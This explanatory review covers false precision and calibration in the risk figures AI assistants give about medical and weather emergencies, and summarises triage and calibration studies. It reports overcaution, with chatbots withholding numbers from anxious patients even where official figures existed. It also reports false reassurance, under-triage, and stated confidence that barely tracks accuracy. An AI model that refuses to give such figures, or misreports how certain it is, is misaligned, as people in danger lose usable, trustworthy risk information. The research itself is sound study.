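# False precision in the risk figures AI assistants give in emergencies

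## Risk figures, exactness and calibration

Some people write to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini while they are in danger. They describe chest pain, water coming up the street or an earthquake that has just stopped, and ask how likely the worst outcome is. The reply may contain a risk estimate, which is a stated probability that a harmful event will happen or is already happening. Doctors and weather forecasters have used such estimates for decades, and most of the terms for judging them come from statistics, medicine and forecasting.

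In an invented example, a man of 58 tells an AI assistant that his chest has felt tight for twenty minutes and asks how likely it is that he is having a heart attack. The assistant puts the chance at 17.3% and advises him to call an ambulance. Judging whether 17.3% is a good figure involves several questions, and answering one often does not answer the others.

### What counts as an emergency

"Emergency" here means a situation with little time, possible serious harm and incomplete information, and often a frightened person. Medical examples are chest pain, a severe allergic reaction and a head injury. Natural hazard examples are an overflowing river, a wildfire moving toward a town, and the hours after an earthquake, when an aftershock could bring down a damaged building.

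People can easily underestimate how incomplete the information is. In the Netherlands, trained staff with a fixed list of questions take calls about chest pain outside office hours. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, examined the records of 1,254 such callers. The type of pain was missing from 35% of the records, accompanying symptoms from 41%, and the course of the pain over time from 69%. Fear is a further complication because it is both a reaction to the emergency and evidence about it. *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* (Manten, Hummel and colleagues, 2025) lists anxiety among the symptoms that can accompany chest pain.

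Risk is hard to judge even when a doctor sees the patient in person, and an AI assistant usually has only what the person types. *The HEART-GP strategy for ruling out acute coronary syndrome* (Melessen, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dutch general practitioners refer 40–70% of their chest-pain patients to an emergency department, yet 8–19% of cases of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack or unstable angina) are initially missed.

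### Exactness, accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Exactness is how finely a figure divides the scale. "17.3%" distinguishes the man's risk from 17.2% or 17.4%, while "about one in six" does not. Anyone can see a figure's exactness in the reply, unlike its other properties. False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. If the evidence can distinguish 10% from 30% but not 17% from 18%, "17.3%" is falsely precise. Exact figures also need not reflect fine distinctions between people. In *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of risk prediction from hospital records, seven values made up 75% of one model's stated estimates.

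Accuracy means closeness to the truth, which is hard to judge for a single probability. If an assistant tells a man there is a 17.3% chance that he is having a heart attack, the hospital will find out whether he is, but neither result would prove the figure wrong. Only a large number of similar cases could do that. If four in ten such men turned out to be having heart attacks, 17.3% would be badly wrong despite its precision, and the vaguer estimate "somewhere between 30% and 50%" would be right.

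Two further properties, calibration and discrimination, describe a set of estimates as a whole. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), also known as the C-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The Dutch telephone protocol scored 0.62 for major events, which suggests that a description over the phone may contain little information for estimating risk.

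AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every figure would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. A model can also be calibrated without distinguishing between people at all. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) points out that a model which gives everybody the average rate is calibrated by definition. Such a model would give the same percentage to a healthy 20-year-old and to a 70-year-old with clammy skin.

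Poor calibration can change how many people get treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British heart-disease calculators on two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select.

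Researchers nonetheless tend to report only discrimination. *CURA* (2026) finds this in most studies of language models that predict risk from clinical notes, and *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* finds it in work on appendicitis in children. A high AUC shows that a model ranks patients well by risk, but not that a particular percentage is accurate.

### Scoring a set of estimates

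Two scores recur in this field. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts similar estimates into groups, takes the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

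ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |observed frequencyₘ − average stated probabilityₘ|

Suppose an assistant puts the risk at 80% in each of ten cases and the event happens in six. The observed frequency is 60%, 20 points below the stated risk, so the ECE is 0.20. The six events each contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier score and the four non-events each contribute (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.28. The table compares this with two other ways of answering the same ten cases.

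| Estimates for the ten cases | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six with the event, 10% for the four without | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The set that gives everybody 60% has the best ECE, even though it doesn't distinguish between cases. The Brier score is much better for the set that picked out the right cases, although its percentages were somewhat off. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the general reason. Anyone can push ECE toward zero by always stating the overall average, whereas the Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", which rewards stating the true probability. ECE also depends on how the tester groups the predictions.

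Ten cases are weak evidence of whether an 80% risk figure is well calibrated. Even if the true risk were exactly 80%, about one in eight groups of ten cases would have six or fewer events. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a leading model state its chance of resolving each of a set of mathematical conjectures, then had it try 87 of them. The stated chances averaged 0.617, and the success rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between those two figures, so nearly all the error was overconfidence. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 the model would have received by stating 10.3% for every problem. More often than not, the model did give higher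 chances to the problems it went on to solve, so it had some discrimination but hardly any calibration.

### The chance of the event and confidence in the answer

The model in that experiment was estimating answer confidence, the probability that an assistant's own answer is correct. The man with the tight chest was asking about an event in his body instead.

For a yes-or-no question, the risk can be calculated from the assistant's confidence in its answer. If it answers "no heart attack" with 83% confidence, the implied chance of a heart attack is 17%. In a longer reply, the confidence may refer to the advice instead. An assistant might justifiably be 95% confident in its advice to call an ambulance when the chance of a heart attack is 17%, because that risk is high enough to warrant the call. A frightened reader who sees "95%" could easily mistake it for the chance of a heart attack.

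An ideal assistant should be almost certain about which arteries supply the heart, since that question has a settled answer, but much less certain about the man's chest, since the same few typed lines fit people who are having heart attacks and people who are not. Cruz and colleagues point out that questions in the usual benchmarks have one right answer each, so an accurate model needs high confidence to be calibrated. Where the facts given leave the outcome open, the best predictor would often show low confidence. To test for that, they used US census records, in which people with the same listed characteristics can have different incomes.

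Most calibration research on language models measures answer confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines confidence as the estimated probability that a specific answer is correct, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define calibration in the same terms. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 leading models this way and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% across 11 models whose answers were right 79% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through developers' public reports on nine recent model families and found no calibration results.

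One test by Michael and colleagues, LifeEval, comes closer to the emergency question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year window, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, against a true 9.6%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason step by step were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The models tested have since been superseded. The stated probabilities also measure confidence in a guess, so a good result on LifeEval would be only indirect evidence about estimates of the risk of heart attacks or floods.

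### Reference classes

A probability for one person has to be based on what happened to other people. Those past cases are called the reference class, and the choice of class can change the figure a lot.

The share of chest-pain patients who have acute coronary syndrome varies widely by setting. In primary care it is 1.5–3.6%, according to figures cited in *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*. Among the Dutch out-of-hours callers studied by Manten, Hummel and colleagues, it was 5.4% for women and 8.5% for men. At 14 emergency departments in Tunisia it was 49.7%, as *Management of acute coronary syndrome in emergency departments* reports. The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest, presumably largely because each setting sees different patients.

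The choice also matters within a single setting. *Chest pain in the ambulance; prevalence, causes and outcome* (Pedersen, Stengaard and colleagues, 2019) covers 10,033 ambulance journeys for chest pain in one Danish region. Heart attacks accounted for 10.5% of them. The rate for the wider category of acute cardiac diagnoses was 2% under the age of 30, 15% at 50–59 and 19% at 60–69. By sex, it was 11% in women and 18% in men. The invented man of 58 belongs to several of these groups, so a figure in the teens looks defensible for him if he resembles the Danish patients. But they had already gone by ambulance, while he has only typed a message, and the Danish data don't show how to correct for that difference.

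In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek argues that every interpretation of probability faces a version of the reference class problem, whether it treats probabilities as frequencies or as degrees of belief. In practice, a well-calibrated tool can become poorly calibrated in a new setting, and the direction of the error is hard to predict. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease built on data from patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Its estimates were too high in Innsbruck, even though 44% of patients there had the disease, which might have suggested they would be too low.

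Natural hazards raise the same problem. The yearly chance of flooding at an address comes from a reference class of ordinary years, so it is close to useless once the river has topped its bank.

### The support behind a number

Narrowing the reference class to people who closely resemble the person asking makes a risk figure more relevant, but it leaves fewer cases to base the figure on. In the Danish study, 22% of unresponsive patients had an acute cardiac diagnosis, but that was two patients out of nine, too few for the percentage to be very informative.

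A probability is separate from the uncertainty about it. If 2,000 of 10,000 similar people had the event, the estimate is 20%, with a standard 95% interval from about 19% to 21%. If two of ten did, the estimate is still 20%, but the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. A guess of 20% has no such count behind it, yet all three figures look the same in an assistant's reply.

Medical calculators can show how uncertain a risk estimate is, though many do not. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, use the example of CRASH, a tool for traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The risk is high anywhere in that range. They note that if the interval had run from 8.1% to 89.1%, a doctor might doubt whether the tool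 was precise enough to guide a decision. They want every such model to quantify this uncertainty, but do not want doctors to present it to every patient by default. Their intervals cover only the uncertainty that comes from building a model on a limited sample, so a narrow interval can still be wrong if it comes from the wrong reference class.

Language models have trouble putting into words how uncertain a risk estimate is. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions about floods, drug reactions and other events, and asked them to choose one phrase for the likelihood and another for the uncertainty. The uncertainty phrases tracked the underlying numbers substantially worse than the likelihood phrases did. Giving the models the relevant statistics directly did not fix the problem.

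*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could use their general knowledge to estimate quantities such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of conditions. The models gave each estimate as a range of possible values with probabilities attached. These estimates were about as accurate as ones made from five data points drawn from the real population. On health questions, o4-mini, one of the better models, was more accurate than a sample of five people 74% of the time and a sample of thirty 38% of the time. These were population averages, and newer models may well do better, so the result applies only loosely to a man with a tight chest. More worrying for him, the models' certainty was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow range from the assistant would have been poor evidence that its 17.3% deserved more trust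 than a guess.

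## What assistants say when an emergency is described to them

Chatbots have often avoided giving numbers when patients asked about medical risk, especially when the patient sounded frightened or the condition was serious. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which simulated patients asked four chatbots what ten risk words, such as "rare" and "possible", meant. Some questions concerned serious conditions and others milder ones, and some used anxious wording. Each chatbot received 800 prompts, and the researchers counted the replies that gave no number.

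| Chatbot | Abstention, all questions | Serious condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Across the four chatbots, the odds of abstaining from giving a number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was serious and 4.63 times as high when the patient's wording was anxious. At the latter ratio, a chatbot that abstained half the time with calm patients would abstain about 82% of the time with anxious ones. Anxious wording also made the replies 69% longer.

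Lack of evidence can't fully excuse these abstentions, because the European Commission has published numerical ranges for four of the ten words. Drug makers use these ranges when describing side effects, and a chatbot could have looked them up.

In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues told the chatbots to always answer with a single probability. The figures were far above the official ranges and closer to what the public takes the words to mean. The table gives the averages for calm questions about mild conditions.

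| Word | European Commission | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% | 58.7% |

Even the lowest figure for "rare", Grok's 1.6%, is 16 times the top of the official range. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the figure also changed significantly with the severity of the condition or the anxiety in the question, although the official definitions depend on neither.

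These results are only indirect evidence about emergencies. The simulated patients asked what a word meant, whereas the man with the tight chest wants to know his own risk, which isn't in any table of definitions. Chatbots might abstain more often on his question, and with better reason. All four models are also out of date.

No published study seems to have counted how often assistants volunteer a percentage when somebody describes a medical or natural emergency. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that AI systems mostly express uncertainty in words, but this refers to AI answers in general. Replies like the invented "17.3%" could therefore be common or very rare. Researchers have measured how good assistants' figures are when asked for them, and how good their advice is.

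### Estimates given on request

Current models readily give a percentage when asked for one. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two intensive care specialists at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey. The task was to predict delayed cerebral ischemia in 216 patients who had bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. This loss of blood supply to brain tissue typically develops 3 to 14 days after the bleed and can kill or disable.

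The model and the specialists saw the same records, first from day 1 only, then with day 3 added, then with day 5. The specialists chose one of four ranges, such as 26–50%, while the model had to write a whole-number percentage. The model gave an estimate in the required format for all 648 requests. Other researchers calculate disease probabilities from a model's token probabilities instead of having it write a number.

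The model ranked patients about as well as the specialists did. Its AUC rose from 0.703 with the first day's data to 0.747 with all three days', and the specialists' AUCs were between 0.712 and 0.764. That is moderate discrimination, and an existing score based on brain swelling in the first scan reached 0.716 without AI. About 30% of the patients with a clear outcome developed the complication, so giving every patient a 30% risk would have produced a Brier score of about 0.21. The model's Brier score was modestly better, at between 0.183 and 0.189. Its percentages were close to calibrated on day 1 and somewhat too high by day 5.

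The model gave less false reassurance than the specialists. Ay and colleagues define false reassurance as rating the risk "low" for a patient who went on to develop the complication. Of 60 patients who developed it, the model rated the risk low for seven using day 1 data and for two using all the data. One specialist did so for between seven and nine, depending on the stage, and the other for between ten and fourteen.

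The model rated the risk low less often than the specialists did, in 22% of all its assessments against about 40% of theirs. Among patients who never developed the complication, it gave the "low" label 31% of the time, against about 53% for the specialists. An assistant that never called any risk low would never falsely reassure anyone, but it would be useless for deciding whom to watch closely. The model's extra caution isn't evidence of better judgment, though it may well be worthwhile for a dangerous and treatable complication.

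The researchers also repeated the requests in new chats for 20 patients, and the percentages differed by 3.9 points on average. Although that is good reproducibility by most standards, a patient whose risk came out at 17% in one chat could easily have got 21% in another, so a decimal place would have been meaningless. The finer scale did carry some information, since the model's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.04 when the researchers sorted its percentages into the specialists' four ranges.

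Alongside each risk estimate, the model gave a second percentage for its confidence in that estimate. This confidence was almost useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones, averaging about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. Roughly a quarter of the predictions with confidence of 75% or more were wrong. A doctor who saw both percentages could reasonably but mistakenly use the second to judge how far to trust the first.

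These results probably overstate what an assistant can do for someone typing at home. The model had scan findings, blood tests and repeated neurological assessments, and its instructions prohibited disclaimers. The study also excluded patients who died before day 5, who were among the sickest.

### Earlier tests of cardiac risk

Older models were much less consistent. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, tested a September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 on two sets of 10,000 simulated patients. They described one set using the seven yes-or-no items of the TIMI score and the other using the five items of the HEART score. Doctors use both checklists to judge how dangerous chest pain is. ChatGPT scored each set five times, in a new chat each time.

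On average, ChatGPT's scores followed the checklists closely, with correlations of 0.898 for TIMI and 0.928 for HEART. For individual patients, however, its score differed from TIMI's 45% of the time and from HEART's 48% of the time. Heston explained in the University of Washington's *AI inconsistently assesses cardiac risk from chest pain* that ChatGPT could give a patient with a TIMI score of 2 a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3. The scores varied most for patients in the middle of the scale, where doctors would presumably find help most useful.

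The weights that ChatGPT reported explain much of the variation. TIMI gives one point for each item, but ChatGPT made up its own weights, which changed from run to run. Recent aspirin use counted for 0.70 points in one run and −0.35 in another, so the same fact could raise or lower a patient's estimated risk.

ChatGPT-4 did much better when it applied a published rule. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test by Safranek and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 assigned the correct HEART risk group in every run, and ChatGPT-3.5 did so in 81.5% of runs. This suggests that the trouble in Heston and Lewis's experiment came more from inventing a scoring method than from the arithmetic. Heston and Lewis also used simulated patients, so their experiment measured agreement with the checklists and couldn't show whether any of the scores predicted heart attacks.

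ChatGPT-3.5 had already done badly in 2023 on the Pooled Cohort Equations, a published formula for the risk of cardiovascular disease. Its percentages for 500 invented patients were consistently too low and correlated only moderately with the correct ones (0.46). Entering the same data again for a smaller group of patients produced different percentages. Its estimates also rose when the prompt placed the patients at a clinic for people with little access to care and fell when it placed them in an affluent suburb, although the formula uses neither detail.

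GPT-5.5's 3.9-point average difference suggests that newer models are steadier, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

### Advice on how urgently to seek care

Researchers have studied the advice assistants give much more than the percentages they state. Advice to see a doctor within two days implies that the immediate danger is small, even if the reply contains no figure. Such advice is indirect evidence of the assistant's risk estimate, because it also depends on how the assistant weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip.

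The best-known test is of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions written by doctors, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The feature had to choose among four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. In the emergencies with a single correct answer, 33 of its 64 replies (52%) understated the urgency by advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

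That percentage rests on only two medical scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack that had persisted despite repeated use of an inhaler in 28 of 32 replies. It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a tear in the body's main artery, it did not under-triage in any of 128 replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes classic presentations but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. This is plausible but far from established, because the comparison covers only six scenarios.

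More information did not reliably help. All five errors on ketoacidosis came when the description included test results, and none when it gave only symptoms. Several of the mistaken replies described individual results as reassuring. In borderline cases, adding another person's comment, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, raised the share of replies with shifted advice from 3.3% to 13.3%.

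The test could also have produced useful evidence about stated confidence. The prompt, printed in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, required a confidence figure from 0 to 100% after every choice, but the article doesn't report whether the figure was lower when the advice was wrong.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, but the test allowed none. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model. Pulse's headline is misleading, because the figure refers to replies about two emergencies.

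Independent evidence supports part of OpenAI's objection. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, ran a partial replication on five newer models. They presented the asthma case 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 forced choices and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but both recommended it in all 25 free-text replies. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

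The researchers couldn't access ChatGPT Health, so their results don't clear it. When they wrote the asthma case as a patient might describe it and let the models answer in free text, the five models together still got 5 of 25 replies wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, which made no errors on that version, recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 replies to the original study's asthma prompts. Small changes in presentation seem to affect the advice a great deal, and in different ways for different models. If having to pick one letter can change the advice, having to pick one percentage might also distort a risk estimate, but none of these experiments tested that.

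Free-text tests of newer models have found fewer missed emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three models in July 2026. Respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which model had written them. Of the 50 questions describing situations that required immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. For ChatGPT-5.5 that is four questions, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%.

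*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in August on 50 messages in Chinese, each sent three times with no instructions about format. Half described urologic emergencies such as testicular torsion, in which a twisted cord cuts off the blood supply. Four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended hospital for every emergency. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 93% of replies, and for 3 of the 25 emergencies at least one of its three replies recommended something less urgent. A person with one of those emergencies could have got right or wrong advice, depending on the reply.

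| Test | Model | Emergency replies | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 64 | 52% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 128 | 0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues, breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues, breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |
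| Cai and colleagues, urologic emergencies | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 | 0% |
| Cai and colleagues, urologic emergencies | Claude Opus 4.8 | 75 | 7% |

The choice of cases could explain most of the differences between tests, since the same product scored 52% and 0% on different emergencies. The table therefore isn't reliable evidence that assistants improved from January to August. An assistant could also achieve a low rate by sending everybody to hospital. Cai and colleagues point out that this rule would have missed no emergencies in their test but been wrong about the half of the messages that weren't emergencies. The models they tested did much better, keeping at least 96% of the non-emergencies out of the emergency department.

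Messages written by researchers are probably easier for assistants than real cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 with the physicians who had seen the patients, using records of 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. The best model's agreement with the physicians was 0.467, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the models generally rated cases as more urgent than the physicians had. However, the models were older, and the physicians' judgments can also be wrong.

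### Severe weather

In severe weather, unlike with chest pain, an official warning may already exist. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) reports that an assistant's answers depend heavily on whether it can see that warning. He noticed that a preparedness assistant without access to alerts told a user in Tucson, Arizona, that there were none, when the US National Weather Service had issued two. To find out how often this happens, he recorded 69 cases with real alerts and replayed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in October 2026.

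Without the alerts, 26 of the 69 replies (38%) gave false reassurance, meaning they denied that there was an alert or a hazard. These replies described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but none repeated the outright denial from Tucson. When the model received the alerts with the same neutral instructions, none of its replies gave false reassurance.

Fadurudeen instructed the model to say that it couldn't see live alerts and to refer people to official sources. Only 12 of the 69 replies mainly did so, and 31 still gave false reassurance, which is no improvement on the earlier 26. This suggests that adding one line to the instructions may not fix overconfident answers.

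Even with access to alerts, the model with neutral instructions raised some degree of alarm in 28 of the 32 cases where no alert was active. With the assistant's normal instructions, which included a sentence telling it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, the number fell to zero. When the model received only a question about how to prepare in a named place, it asked what the person was preparing for in all 69 cases and gave no guidance about the location. That reply is reasonable when there is no emergency, but it delays help if a river is already rising.

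This was a small test, and Fadurudeen both built the assistant and graded every reply. He also rewrote the grading categories after a first pass, which reduced the false reassurance rate for the normal version from 9% to zero. None of the alerts was in the Weather Service's "extreme" category. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the collection period, so short-lived warnings for flash floods and tornadoes were the most likely to be missing. The large difference between having alerts and not having them is probably real, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

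Fadurudeen's test graded wording and severity labels, and the models in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' flood examples only chose phrases, so neither provides information about percentages.

The studies point to two separate faults. When told to give a number, models have given poorly supported figures, such as a confidence percentage that barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Without such an instruction, the 2025 chatbots mostly gave no number, even where an official one existed, and they gave numbers least often to anxious patients. A blanket instruction to correct one fault could easily make the other worse.

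## Stated percentages compared with token probabilities

The model wrote the 17.3% in the invented reply to the man with the tight chest as text, one token (a word or word piece) at a time, just as it wrote the advice to call an ambulance. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a developer with the right access can read those probabilities directly. On exam questions, they are often a better measure of a model's uncertainty than the percentages it writes, as many researchers had hoped. But the risk of a heart attack is a different kind of quantity, and a token probability can be a poor guide to it even when the model works as intended.

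### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a model is to ask for a percentage. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave models a hospital patient's measurements and asked how likely the patient was to have, for example, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They took the number the model wrote as its estimate.

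A developer can use token probabilities instead. Suppose a developer gives a model the man's description, asks whether he is having a heart attack, and tells it to answer only yes or no. Before writing anything, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Say "Yes" gets 0.12, "No" gets 0.60, and the other 0.28 is spread over openings such as "I" and "Call". The developer ignores the other openings and rescales the two that matter, which is called normalizing:

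P(yes) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60) = 0.167

The estimate is 16.7%. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) do the same with multiple-choice questions in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, dividing each option letter's probability by the total for all the letters.

The estimate depends on which tokens the developer counts. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that different strings can describe the same event, and that it is not obvious how to count a reply like "probably heads" when tallying heads and tails. If 0.10 of the leftover probability in the man's case were on "Possibly", counting that as a yes would raise the estimate from 17% to 27%.

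The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the answers can differ. If 2 of 10 replies say yes, the estimate is 20%. Ten replies can only give multiples of 10%, so a finer estimate needs many more. This is a slow way of measuring the token probability when the model answers immediately, but when it reasons first, the method also averages over different lines of reasoning.

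*TRIAGE* reports that, for patient risk, averaging yes-or-no answers beat a single stated probability only at around 30 replies per question, and that the cost rises in proportion to the number of replies. The company running an assistant could generate 30 replies at once, but a frightened person is unlikely to ask the same question in 30 separate chats.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
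|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | One reply | Anyone |
| Sampled answers | Many replies to the same question | Developers, or a patient user with many new chats |
| Token probability | The model's output probabilities | Developers, if the model is open or its provider supplies them |

Not all providers supply token probabilities. For *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues could get them from OpenAI's models in 2024, but had to leave out Claude and Gemini, whose programming interfaces did not return them. Terranova and colleagues wrote in 2026 that token probabilities were often still unavailable for leading commercial models.

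Token probabilities are harder to use when a model reasons before answering. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) notes that the answer then no longer appears at a fixed position, which makes the right token hard to find automatically. Even when a developer finds it, its probability may reveal little. If the model has just written three paragraphs arguing that the pain comes from a strained muscle, "No" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the argument was. *TRIAGE* describes this kind of one-sidedness in the open model gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning about patients typically supported one outcome instead of weighing both.

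### How a stated figure arises

A stated percentage could be a rough report of the token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where they work. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer. The researchers wanted to know whether the model worked out the rating while answering or only when asked for it.

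A model processes text in layers, and researchers can alter its internal activity at a single token and layer to see whether the output changes. The important position was the line break immediately after the answer. Adding activity typical of high confidence there raised the later rating, and adding activity typical of low confidence lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25. At the colon just before the rating, the same change worked best in layers 30–35. The change had no effect at the token right after the line break.

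In another experiment, the researchers copied the model's activity at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the model's direct access to the question and answer when it produced the rating changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more often than in a control test. With a shorter prompt, blocking access to the line break changed it about 21% of the time. The model therefore seems to mostly assess its answer as it finishes writing it, store the assessment just afterwards and retrieve it when asked for a rating. The main results also held for a smaller model, and most of them held for a model that reasons before answering.

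The rating reflected much more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the rest as a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question, though a richer assessment is not necessarily more accurate.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy and stated confidence are largely separate inside three small open models. They had each model answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right. They then trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict accuracy from the model's internal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model was right. The model's activity therefore contained good information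 about its accuracy, even when nobody had asked about confidence.

A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's possible internal activity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so changing the activity along one direction would barely affect the other probe's reading.

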